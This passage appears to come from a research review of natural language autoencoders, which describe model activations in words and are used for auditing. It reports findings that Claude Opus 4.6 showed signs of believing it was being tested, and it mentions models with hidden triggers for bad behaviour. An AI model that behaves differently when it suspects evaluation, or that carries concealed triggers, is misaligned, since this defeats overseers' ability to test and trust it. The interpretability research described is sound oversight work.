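Reading activations can also recover information that a model has no particular reason to hide. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave Qwen either the text itself or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. With nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

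This is a better example of latent knowledge than a planted secret, because Qwen could not reliably report the information even when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the autoencoder would add less for that model.

Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving mathematical problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the vector may replace details useful to an auditor. They reduced false statements by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions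 became vague.

Another test concerned why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had misled it. Better autoencoders didn't improve these judgments, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing thought the activations might contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, in which case even a perfect interpreter of those activations would not help.

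In all these scored tests, people already had the answer, or could get it from records or another model. The secrets also had simple descriptions in human terms, such as a word, a gender or an instruction, so the tests avoid ontology mismatch. The fact lists for the censored models came from GPT-4.1-mini. If Qwen knew something true that GPT-4.1-mini never mentioned, revealing it would not raise the proportion of facts recovered.

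Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a question whose answer can't be checked when they asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. Anthropic found signs of this belief in the descriptions for 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of conversations from ordinary use. The researchers couldn't check the belief directly, so they changed the situation and looked at whether the signs changed as expected. Making the tests more realistic generally reduced these signs, as did pushing the activations away from the idea of being tested.

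These results support using the descriptions to compare situations, but they don't show how strongly the model believed anything in a single case. The method also requires people to know which changes should make the belief more or less likely. People won't know what to change if they have no concept of the kind of tampering a thief uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser might be unable to put some information into words. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.
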